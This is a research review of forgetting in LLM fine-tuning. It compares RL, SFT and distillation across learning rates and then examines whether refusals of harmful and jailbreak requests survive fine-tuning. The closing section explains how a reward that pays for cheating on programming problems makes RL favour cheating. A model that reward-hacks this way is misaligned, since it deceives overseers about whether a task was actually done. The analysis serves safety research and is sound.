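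The results were similar for Qwen3-VL models of three sizes, each trained on three tasks. With 1,280 random sequences as anchors, the largest loss on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% of the original score. GRPO with a KL penalty on the training prompts lost as much as 36.0% on one benchmark. On Google's Gemma 4 E2B, it lost up to 52.7%, while random anchors limited the loss to 3.6%.

These comparisons suggest that limiting drift on prompts outside the new task matters more than limiting it on the new task itself. However, the anchored runs also used GSPO instead of GRPO and a measure of distance other than KL, so the choice of prompts was not the only difference. Measuring drift on the training prompts in both sets of models would show whether the anchored models kept their abilities despite drifting just as far on the new task, or whether the anchors limited drift there too.

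## Does the on-policy advantage survive when learning rate and objective are matched?

Studies that compare RL with SFT often run the two at very different learning rates. Lai and colleagues used a rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL. Chen and colleagues may have done something similar. Their paper lists a rate of 0.000005 for the larger models, but Joshi and colleagues, who reran the experiments, report that the released SFT script uses 0.00005 for Llama 3.1 8B. A higher rate changes the model more at each update, so it could account for some of the forgetting that these studies attribute to off-policy data.

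Two studies from late 2026 test this. Piskorz and colleagues fix the training procedure and change only the source of the training text, which they can do because they study distillation instead of RL. Joshi and colleagues keep the SFT method unchanged and look for better settings.

### One teacher, with either model writing

In their main experiments, Piskorz and colleagues distilled Llama 3.1 8B, the teacher, into Llama 3.2 1B, the student. They trained a separate teacher for each of three tasks (medical questions, science questions, and Countdown puzzles with three numbers) and froze it before distillation. Either the student or the teacher generated the answers, and the loss was either the forward or the reverse KL between their predictions for each next token. They ran each combination at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00005, for 150 updates on 32 prompts each. They measured forgetting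 as the fall in the average score on seven benchmarks, which cover knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following, programming, emotional understanding, social bias and toxic language.

Whichever model wrote the answers, this average changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The big losses were on MMLU-Pro, programming, instruction following and emotional understanding, while truthfulness and bias scores rose slightly in most runs. Most of the decline came in the first 50 updates.

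The forward-KL runs give the cleanest comparison. Accuracy on the target tasks averaged 71% to 73% at both learning rates, whether or not the student wrote the training answers, so runs at the same learning rate also happen to match in number of updates and target gain. If training on its own answers protected the student from forgetting, the effect should have appeared here, but it didn't. The higher learning rate lowered the student's scores on its old abilities by more than ten points without improving its accuracy on the target tasks.

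A finer sweep on Countdown, from 0.00001 to 0.00006, gave the same picture. Forgetting rose steadily with the rate for both authors, and at nearly every rate the student forgot slightly less when the teacher wrote the answers. Piskorz and colleagues also blended the two authors by sampling each token $v$ from

$$\pi_\lambda(v) \propto \pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\;\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2},$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the student alone and −1 the teacher alone, and values beyond those exaggerate whatever distinguishes one model from the other. Forgetting varied little along this range. In a repeat with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had a single seed, the higher rate caused more forgetting as the text moved towards the student, the opposite of what the on-policy hypothesis predicts.

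The answers in these tasks were short, and small differences between student and teacher might matter more over a long chain of reasoning. Piskorz and colleagues therefore ran a test on mathematics, where the teacher's answers averaged 622 tokens. The lower learning rate again roughly preserved old abilities, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The higher rate cut the average score on those abilities from about 41.4% to between 33.7% and 35.9%. Each condition had only one run. They also found no support for the on-policy hypothesis when they turned off gradient clipping, which caps the size of unusually large updates. Without clipping, on-policy text with forward KL led to especially heavy forgetting.

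The forward-KL comparison is weaker because, early in training on the science task, the student's samples turned into nearly random strings of tokens before recovering. For a while, its samples were nothing like the text it would normally write. But the student's text stayed coherent under reverse KL, and those runs also forgot little at the lower learning rate and a lot at the higher one.

A more serious limit is that the student is trained to match the same teacher wherever the text comes from. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL forgets less because any correct answer earns the reward, so the model can settle on the correct answers it already favoured. A teacher that sets a target probability for every token removes that freedom. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sampling from the current model doesn't protect old abilities by itself, but it is much less informative about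 sampling combined with a reward.

### Where the student's own text helped

On-policy text made a large difference to learning when the loss was reverse KL. On the medical questions at the lower rate, the student averaged 69.3% when it wrote the answers and 5.7% when the teacher did, although the second figure varied a lot between seeds. The gradients show why. For a token $v$, the two losses change the student's raw score for that token in proportion to

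$$\text{forward: } \pi_S(v) - \pi_T(v), \qquad \text{reverse: } \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - D\right],$$

where $D$ is the reverse KL at that position. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.1% where the teacher gives it 50%. Forward KL pushes on that token with a strength of about 0.5, but reverse KL with only about 0.007, because the formula multiplies everything by the student's own tiny probability. Reverse KL therefore teaches little about things the student would never say. In the other direction, a token that the student likes and the teacher considers almost impossible can produce an arbitrarily large update. Both problems depend on which text the models are looking at, so reverse KL needs suitable text and forward KL copes with almost any.

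Students that had trained on their own answers to three-number Countdown puzzles also scored 10 to 15% higher on the harder four-number puzzles than students that had trained on the teacher's answers, under both losses. But when Piskorz and colleagues then trained the students with RL on four-number puzzles for 300 steps, the best final results came from students that had learned from the teacher's answers, even though they started near zero.

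In the exception most relevant to forgetting, Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into an English-speaking student. The student switched almost entirely to Spanish in every setup except on-policy text with reverse KL. When the student begins in English, the teacher still gives English continuations some probability, and reverse KL lets the student keep to those. Answering in English is an old behaviour unrelated to answering the science questions correctly, and none of the seven benchmarks was designed to detect its loss. So on-policy sampling can preserve old behaviours in this setting, but only with an objective that doesn't require the student to cover the teacher's whole distribution.

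### Retuning the SFT baselines

Joshi and colleagues reran four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with three seeds each. They first used the released SFT settings, then changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update). Each cell shows the gain on the target task, then the drop on prior tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and target task | SFT, released settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
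|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.34 / 33.00 | 12.13 / −0.55 | 11.95 / 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.56 / 25.92 | 18.16 / 1.60 | 21.39 / 1.97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.32 / 24.00 | 6.23 / 2.72 | 8.65 / 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.25 / 20.77 | 24.61 / 3.88 | 21.60 / 0.26 |

The first row is the case where SFT forgot the most in the original study. With a fifth of the learning rate and batches of 16 instead of 128, SFT learned more than before, matched GRPO and showed no forgetting. On IFEval, the retuned 8B run used a learning rate of 0.000005, the same rate the original paper lists.

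Subtracting each drop from its corresponding gain gives a rough overall score, on which GRPO led SFT by 16 to 34 points at the released settings. After SFT was retuned, GRPO led by 2.9 points for the 8B model on IFEval, 5.1 for the 1B model on MMLU and 0.6 for the 1B model on IFEval, while SFT led by 2.0 for the 8B model on MMLU. The SFT settings therefore account for most of the original gap. But GRPO still led in three of the four cases, even though it ran at only one learning rate and Joshi and colleagues had picked the SFT settings for good retention. GRPO's MMLU gain varied by 3.9 points between seeds, so the 2.0-point lead is within the noise, as is the 0.6-point lead, but the 5.1-point lead is not. GRPO had a KL penalty only in the three cases where it led, so the penalty may have contributed.

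Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown because the SFT answers that Chen and colleagues released for it contain no reasoning. That may partly explain the original Countdown results. A model that learns to answer without reasoning has less to gain on a puzzle that requires trial and error, and it could start answering other prompts the same way.

They also revisited the work of Shenfeld and colleagues on self-distillation (SDFT), in which the model learns from its own answers with a copy of itself that has seen a demonstration as the teacher. On tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B started at 41.24% and averaged 64.97% on six older benchmarks. Three configurations ended up like this:

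| Method, learning rate, batch size | Tool use (%) | Older benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 0.00005, 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| SFT, 0.00001, 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |
| SDFT, 0.00001, 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 |

A developer who looked only at tool use would pick the first configuration over the second, gaining 1.03 points on tool use but losing 9.27 points of retention. The tool-use test set has 97 problems, so 1.03 points is one problem. A little over half of the retention difference comes from instruction following, where the first configuration scored 40% and the second 70%, and most of the rest comes from programming and truthfulness. MMLU scores barely changed in either configuration.

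Training on tasks in sequence gave a similar result. SFT on chemistry questions and then on tool use destroyed the chemistry skill when the learning rate was 0.00005 throughout, as Shenfeld and colleagues had reported. Joshi and colleagues then lowered the learning rate to 0.00001 and the batch size to 16 for the tool-use stage only. The model learned tool use and kept its chemistry skill about as well as with SDFT.

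### Choosing settings for gain and retention together

Hand-picked examples can show that SFT is able to retain old abilities, but not that a developer would find the right settings. Joshi and colleagues therefore ran a full search, with seven learning rates and three batch sizes for SFT, and twice as many combinations for SDFT because its teacher has a setting of its own. For each method they chose the configuration with the best sum of target gain and change in prior abilities, mostly on validation data. (Tool use had too few problems to split, so there the same problems served for choosing and for reporting.) The prior abilities came from nine categories of test. This gave the following gains and drops, in percentage points:

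| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chemistry | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

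SDFT and SFT performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, models of both sizes learned more and forgot less with SDFT than with SFT. The 7B model's score on the MATH benchmark fell by about 19 points after SFT on the bar exam and by 2 after SDFT, but its instruction-following score fell by about 23 points with both.

The bar exam is also the task where limits on forgetting matter most. If the 7B model may lose at most two points of prior ability, SFT can gain 7.3 points and SDFT 8.6. If it may lose three points, SFT still gains 7.3 but SDFT gains 18.5. So on at least one task, no SFT setting in the search came close to an on-policy method. It's not clear why the bar exam differs from the other tasks. Its training set had only 1,501 questions, and many test questions are rewordings of training questions, so some of the gain is recall.

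SDFT's settings also had to be chosen carefully. On the bar exam, choosing them by new-task performance alone added 0.1 points of gain and 3.1 points of forgetting. On chemistry, choosing settings this way added 2.2 points of gain for SFT but lowered retention by 7.1 points, while for SDFT it added about 1.3 points of gain and lowered retention by 3.2. SDFT had a wider range of learning rates between noticeable forgetting (2 points) and catastrophic forgetting (12 points), and it usually forgot less beyond that range. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT training costs 1.9 times as much as SFT, or 1.3 times once evaluation is included.

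SFT at a high learning rate seems to damage mainly the ability to produce a proper answer. At the highest learning rate in the search, across tasks and both methods, scores fell by roughly 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form writing and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Much of the knowledge may still be there, which affects how to interpret "forgetting" across the literature.

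### Why small steps preserve more

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already shown the effect of the learning rate in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, at two rates. At 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8% on MedCalc and 38.1% on general tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following. At 0.000001, they averaged 53.4% and 69.2%. The higher rate raised the average MedCalc score by 2.4 points but lowered the general average by 31 points, and it did not improve Gemma 3 4B’s MedCalc score.

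A learning rate that is safe in one experiment can be harmful in another, so a developer can't copy a safe rate from someone else's paper. The rate that ruined Lin and colleagues' models was the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tried, and at that rate Llama 3.1 8B learned IFEval with a drop of 1.6 points.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) offer an explanation for both facts in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four models of one billion parameters on conversations and compared runs at the same training loss. Runs with higher learning rates had lost more of the model's general ability, so the extra forgetting did not come from fitting the data better. The model's internal features had also turned further in these runs, as measured by the average angle between the main directions in which the activations of the starting model and the trained model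 vary.

To see why, they looked at each single update. The features turn roughly in proportion to the size of the step, but each further increase in step size lowers the loss by less. For example, if a step of size $s$ lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$, a step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.18, which is 1.1 units of movement per unit of improvement. A step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, which is 2 units of movement per unit of improvement. Enough small steps therefore give the same improvement as a large one while disturbing the features less.

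This fits the retuned MMLU run well. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gave the model eight times as many updates over the same data, each at a fifth of the learning rate. The product of learning rate and number of updates was therefore 1.6 times as large, so the weights could have moved 1.6 times as far as in the batch-128 run. Yet the retuned run learned more and, unlike the batch-128 run, forgot nothing. Forgetting in these runs evidently depends on how the weights move as well as on how much training the model gets.

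The same analysis suggests why safe rates differ between models. The more steeply the loss curves around a model's parameters, a property called sharpness, the smaller the step that overshoots. Rofin and colleagues found that sharpness rises when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, as most do. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning at a fixed rate jumped at the point in pretraining where that decay began. They acknowledge that the link from rate decay to sharpness rests partly on correlations. They also measured training loss rather than performance on new examples of the task, so their results don't show which rate gives the best trade-off in practice.

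None of this makes the training text irrelevant. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how much the loss on old data can rise while the loss on new data falls by a fixed amount $\Delta$:

$$\text{rise on old data} \;\le\; k_1\,\Delta + k_2\,\Delta^2\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of each step in the model's output distribution, which grows with the learning rate. Only the second term shrinks with smaller steps, so the bound does not guarantee zero forgetting however small the steps are. Both constants depend mainly on how strongly training pushes on tokens that the model considered unlikely. Lin and colleagues also show that the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of such tokens per example. Their experiments agree with this in one case, where training on product labels without any reasoning to imitate worked about as well at the higher learning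 rate as at the lower one.

Text that a model writes itself contains few tokens to which it assigns low probability. If the theorem describes real training, a model should therefore be able to train on its own correct answers at a higher learning rate without forgetting than it could on answers from another source. This would reconcile much of the evidence, because the learning rate would determine whether a given run forgets, while the source of the text would determine how wide the range of safe rates is.

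An experiment in the same paper supports this. Lin and colleagues multiplied the loss on each token by a power of the probability the model gave it, so that surprising tokens counted for less. At a learning rate of 0.000005, this raised the general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered MedCalc accuracy only from 55.8% to 54.2%. Both runs used the same learning rate and answers, so surprising tokens must have caused part of the damage.

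In the distillation experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, an apparent counterexample, training on the student's own text gave no extra tolerance for the higher learning rate. In distillation, however, the teacher supplies the targets. At the start of training, the student gave the tokens in its own answers an average probability of about 80%, while the teacher gave them about 20%, so the student had to match unfamiliar predictions even on familiar text. RL with a correctness reward has no teacher predictions to match, which is one more reason to be careful about applying the distillation result to it.

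### The evidence on the other side

Chen and colleagues had noticed that their Self-SFT runs forgot less at a low learning rate but fell short on the target task. They concluded that SFT faces a trade-off that RL avoids. They tried only two rates, 0.00001 and 0.0001, so they could easily have missed a good setting in between. The retuned SFT runs on Llama 3.2 1B used 0.00002, with much smaller batches. But those runs trained on a larger model's answers, so they don't directly overturn the result for Self-SFT. Joshi and colleagues also found some support for the trade-off in their search. On chemistry, a third epoch at a low rate added only a little, and the best gains still required a higher rate.

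The result in *RL's Razor* is harder to attribute to the choice of settings. Shenfeld and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for SFT than for RL, then compared the best retention each method could reach at a given accuracy. SFT still came out worse. In their toy task with digits and clothes, both methods ran at the same learning rates, and better labels alone let SFT overtake RL, so learning rate can't explain that difference.

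For chemistry, however, results from the two lines of work conflict. Joshi and colleagues trained on the same subset of questions and found an SFT setting that gained 34.6 points with a drop of 1.4. But they used a 7B model, while *RL's Razor* used a 3B one, and the demonstrations may also have differed. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting in the SDFT paper, even when they chose settings for the new task alone, and they don't know why. The size of the remaining gap on this task will be unknown until someone runs both searches on the same model with the same set of answers.

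The best direct evidence that forgetting is less sensitive to training settings under RL than under SFT comes from *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*. It compares GRPO with SFT on Qwen2.5-VL, trained to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, over a range of learning rates and training lengths. GRPO caused very little forgetting at any setting. SFT caused anything from mild to catastrophic forgetting, and the high learning rates that gave it the best accuracy on CIFAR also did the most damage to performance on other tasks.

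A second experiment tested whether the damage reached the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images. After Qwen2-VL had learned a spatial reasoning task through SFT or GRPO, its vision encoder was removed and retrained. Even after retraining, the encoder from the SFT model did worse than the original, while the one from the GRPO model did about as well as the original. At least some SFT forgetting therefore affects the vision encoder and not only how the model words its answers.

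Image classification may make GRPO look more robust than it is, though. When a model already recognises most of the photographs, most of GRPO's updates are zero, so raising the learning rate has little effect. On-policy RL alone was also not enough to prevent forgetting in the robot-control experiments of *Simple Recipe Works*, where it needed a large pretrained model and LoRA adapters.

A method that tolerates bad settings is very useful in practice. Joshi and colleagues could tune SFT for retention because they had nine kinds of test for what they wanted to keep. A developer who doesn't know which abilities users depend on can't do that. A method that forgets little at most reasonable settings protects even the abilities that nobody thought to measure.

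Tuning can take little compute when there are tests of prior abilities. Forgetting is strongly correlated across most abilities, so tuning on three benchmarks (MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest) led to the same settings as tuning on all nine, for both methods and all three tasks. Joshi and colleagues also describe a search that starts with small batches and halves the range of learning rates depending on whether prior abilities have dropped by more than two points. It needed four SFT runs per task instead of 21. It found the best configuration on chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best on the bar exam.

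### GRPO at other learning rates

Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT but ran GRPO at only one learning rate, 0.000005, so their comparison doesn't show how well GRPO would do if it were tuned too. A full search might find settings at which GRPO learns more without forgetting more, which would widen the gap between the two methods again. It might also find learning rates at which GRPO forgets as badly as SFT does.

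GRPO's usable range of learning rates may end early. In the mathematics experiments of Shen and colleagues, training collapsed at rates of 0.000003 and 0.000006. If RL visibly breaks down at rates where SFT still appears to learn, developers will have been choosing low rates for RL just to get it to work. Part of RL's reputation for retaining old abilities would then come from its instability at high rates. That part would still be useful to developers, but it would have nothing to do with whether the model generates its own training answers.

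The Piskorz design has yet to be repeated with a correctness reward instead of distillation. One could train on answers from the current model and on answers from another model, weight both by the same reward, and compare the results at several learning rates. Off-policy answers make such training unstable without corrections, which presumably made distillation the easier place to start. The students were also limited to 1.5 billion parameters to save compute.

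Either experiment would be most informative on unfamiliar tasks. On the recent multimodal tasks that Luo and colleagues selected, GRPO without a KL penalty lost about ten points and SFT lost about twenty. A search over learning rates could show how much of each loss is avoidable, which it can't do on tasks where GRPO loses almost nothing.

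## Do the findings hold for safety behaviour?

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on mathematics usually wants it to keep refusing harmful requests, including those disguised to get past its safety training (jailbreaks). Models often lose some of this behaviour even when the training data is harmless. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that SFT on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and MATH made all four models it tested steadily more likely to give harmful answers. If RL generally forgets less than SFT, it should also preserve refusals better. Few experiments test this directly, and their results are more mixed than the averages suggest.

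### Safety scores inside the averages

Chen and colleagues measured safety on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, and WildGuardTest, which covers harmful requests more generally. But they publish only the average drop across these two sets and three other tasks. A model that lost ten points on each safety set and gained seven on each of the other tasks would have an average drop of −0.2, the same as Llama 3.1 8B after GRPO on MMLU. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

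Joshi and colleagues also give only averages for their GRPO runs, but they list each safety set separately for SFT and the on-policy method SDFT. The table shows scores in per cent (higher is safer) at the settings that best combined target gain and retention.

| Model and target task | WildJailbreak: start | SFT | SDFT | WildGuardTest: start | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chemistry | 21.5 | 18.0 | 13.4 | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
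| Qwen 2.5 7B, tool use | 21.5 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, bar exam | 21.5 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chemistry | 32.8 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, tool use | 32.8 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 79.8 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, bar exam | 32.8 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 79.8 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

Both safety scores fell in every row, and the WildJailbreak losses were much larger than the average losses. After SFT on chemistry, the 14B model lost 7.9 points on WildJailbreak but only 1.3 points on average across all nine prior abilities. After SFT on the bar exam, it lost more than half its WildJailbreak score.

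On-policy training did not reliably help. SDFT did worse than SFT on WildJailbreak in four of the six rows and on WildGuardTest in three. The 7B model on chemistry is the most informative case because both methods used the same learning rate and batch size. SFT lost 3.6 points on WildJailbreak and SDFT lost 8.1. SDFT also gained 2.4 points more on chemistry, but that hardly seems enough to explain losing more than twice as much on WildJailbreak.

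Only two of the nine categories that Joshi and colleagues used to choose settings concerned safety, so a developer who cared mainly about refusals might choose different settings and lose less safety. The results show that a model can become easier to jailbreak even when it trains on its own fresh answers, but they don't show what GRPO would do, because SDFT has no correctness reward.

### RL with a correctness reward

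In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared six models before and after RL on mathematics or programming, with rewards that a program can check. They did the same for two SFT models. Each model answered 1,418 prompts designed to elicit harmful content, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, RL lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8. The researchers conclude that this kind of RL maintains safety.

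The individual models tell a less reassuring story. Weighting the published rates by the number of prompts in each test set gives these shares of harmful answers:

| Starting model | Training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 26.0 | 28.6 |
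| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, programming (GRPO) | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL, mathematics (GRPO) | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before RL and so had little safety behaviour to forget. Harmfulness rose in the other four runs, including all three that began with an instruction-tuned model. The 32B model's increase came almost entirely from the largest test set, BeaverTails, where its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The standard errors are about one point, so this increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

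These increases are still far smaller than those of the SFT models, but the comparison is unfair. OpenThinker and s1.1 are public models that other groups trained on different data, and they learned much more than the RL model. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 60.0% and 53.3%, compared with 13.3% for their starting model. The 32B RL model reached only 16.7% and improved by less than a point on two easier benchmarks. It may have kept most of its refusals because it barely changed. Cho and colleagues kept the KL coefficient at or below 0.001 and did not vary it, so their results don't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

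A better test, which none of these studies includes, would be to train two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with each method, until they reached the same accuracy, and then measure refusals separately.

### Why refusals may be harder to protect

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect RL to preserve safety. For one prompt, let $g$ be the probability that a given line of reasoning leads to a correct answer and $s$ the probability that it leads to a safe one. The best policy under the penalised RL objective multiplies the starting probability of each line of reasoning by $w = e^{g/\beta}$. The share of safe answers therefore changes by

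$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where both the covariance and the average use the starting model's probabilities. If correctness and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Training on mathematics can change how a model responds to harmful requests, as it did for the SFT models in *GR-SAP*. This formula doesn't account for that because it treats each prompt separately. It predicts little loss of safety on the training prompts, since almost every answer to a mathematics problem is safe, and no change on harmful requests, since they have no correctness reward. The KL penalty doesn't cover harmful requests either, because it applies only to the training prompts.

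Cho and colleagues prove a second bound for cases where correctness and safety are not independent. It limits the change in safety to the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. If RL only removes the wrong answers from a model that starts with accuracy $p$, this limit is $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$. For any model that starts below 50% accuracy, the limit exceeds 1, the most that safety could change.

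Refusing also differs from solving an equation because it depends on an early choice between two things the model can already do. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) reports that safety training mostly changed the tokens near the start of the answer, where the model decides whether to comply. A small shift at that point can change the whole response. If the chance of opening with a refusal falls from 60% to 40% and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but a fifth of all answers to that request switch from refusing to complying.

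Written reasoning can also affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that suppressing a model's reasoning when it answers can make it safer. The parameters stay the same, so the difference can't be due to forgetting. Training that changes how long a model reasons could therefore change how often it complies without removing anything it knows about harm.

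Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognise that the request is harmful. They told frozen copies of reasoning models that certain requests were harmful and should be refused, then trained the original models on the copies' responses without the instruction. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%. Its refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 0.8% to 2.8%, which is still low.

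All the training text came from the model itself, so it must already have been able to write suitable refusals. The evidence that it could recognise harm is weaker, because the instruction specified which requests were harmful. Still, a higher rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning need not mean the model has lost any knowledge.

### Safety training on the model's own answers

The same experiments test whether training for safety weakens reasoning. Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, combines the self-written refusals with ordinary answers to harmless prompts. A separate safety model removes anything it classifies as unsafe, and the student then trains on the rest with SFT. Two of the methods Lee and colleagues compared it with, SafeChain and STAR-1, use safety reasoning written by larger models.

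Each cell in the table gives a safety average and then a reasoning average. The safety average combines harmful answers on three test sets with refusals of harmless requests, so lower is better. For reasoning, higher is better. The R1-Distill models are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Model | Start | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
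| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe generally made the models much safer with little or no loss of reasoning, though STAR-1 made R1-Distill-8B even safer while lowering its reasoning score by about three points. The methods also differ in their data and training settings, so factors other than who wrote the answers could explain the results.

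In a fairer test, two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, generated data in the same way and were each trained on their own answers or the other's. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning when trained on R1-Distill's answers, but only half a point when trained on its own. R1-Distill-1.5B's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's answers and 8.0 with its own, but its reasoning got worse with Qwen's answers and better with its own. Training on its own answers therefore helped each model keep its reasoning ability, but did not always improve safety the most.

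Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with two methods that keep sampling new answers during training. One was GRPO with a reward from the safety model. The other was on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees the refusal instruction. All the runs used Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
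| Starting model | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

Answers sampled once from the starting model were enough for ThinkSafe, but Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs also used such answers and forgot a great deal. ThinkSafe trained only LoRA adapters, used a learning rate a tenth as high as Chen and colleagues' for small models, and included harmless prompts. Any of these could account for the difference. On the harmless prompts, where the developer wants to keep the model's existing behaviour, the KL term replaced SFT with a loss that kept the model's predictions close to its original ones. This improved both safety and reasoning.

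GRPO improved safety least, possibly because RL can reinforce a refusal only if the model sometimes produces one. Lee and colleagues ran into a related problem when they sampled five answers per prompt without the refusal instruction and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. If a model answers a request safely half the time, this rule keeps the request only 3% of the time, so the training data consists mostly of requests the model already handles well. Qwen3-8B finished with a safety average of 21.3, slightly worse than before training.

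Fresh samples did appear to help in other work on safety training. Erichson and Dong compared on-policy self-distillation with self-distillation on stored answers and with training on data from an outside teacher, using matched data and training all the parameters. On-policy self-distillation gave the best balance of safety and reasoning across two model families, with the largest gains in small models (8.9 points for a 1.5B model and 5.5 for a 0.6B one). *Beyond SFT* (2025) similarly reports a better balance with RL than with SFT. In one test, SFT on STAR-1 data largely preserved scores on competition mathematics but noticeably lowered them on graduate-level science questions.

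How a model learns safety may also affect how well that safety survives later fine-tuning. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes distilling a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining into other models, then fine-tuning those students on GSM8K. Attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning, but the increase was smaller for students that had learned from their own samples. Students that had learned off-policy were sometimes less robust than models with ordinary safety training.

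A stronger KL penalty during safety training can make the resulting safety behaviour less durable. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that safety behaviour trained with its RL method survived later fine-tuning better when the KL coefficient was smaller. This makes sense if the starting model is not very safe, because a strong penalty then keeps the trained model close to behaviour the developer wants to change.

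### When the reward favours misbehaviour

On-policy sampling can at most preserve behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. At the optimum of the penalised RL objective, two answers keep their original relative odds only if they earn equal rewards. Suppose cheating on a programming problem always earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If one honest attempt in a hundred succeeds, the optimal policy with beta at 0.05 raises the odds of cheating over honest attempts about a hundredfold, because it almost eliminates the failed attempts. On-policy sampling doesn't prevent this, because the model generates both kinds of answer itself.

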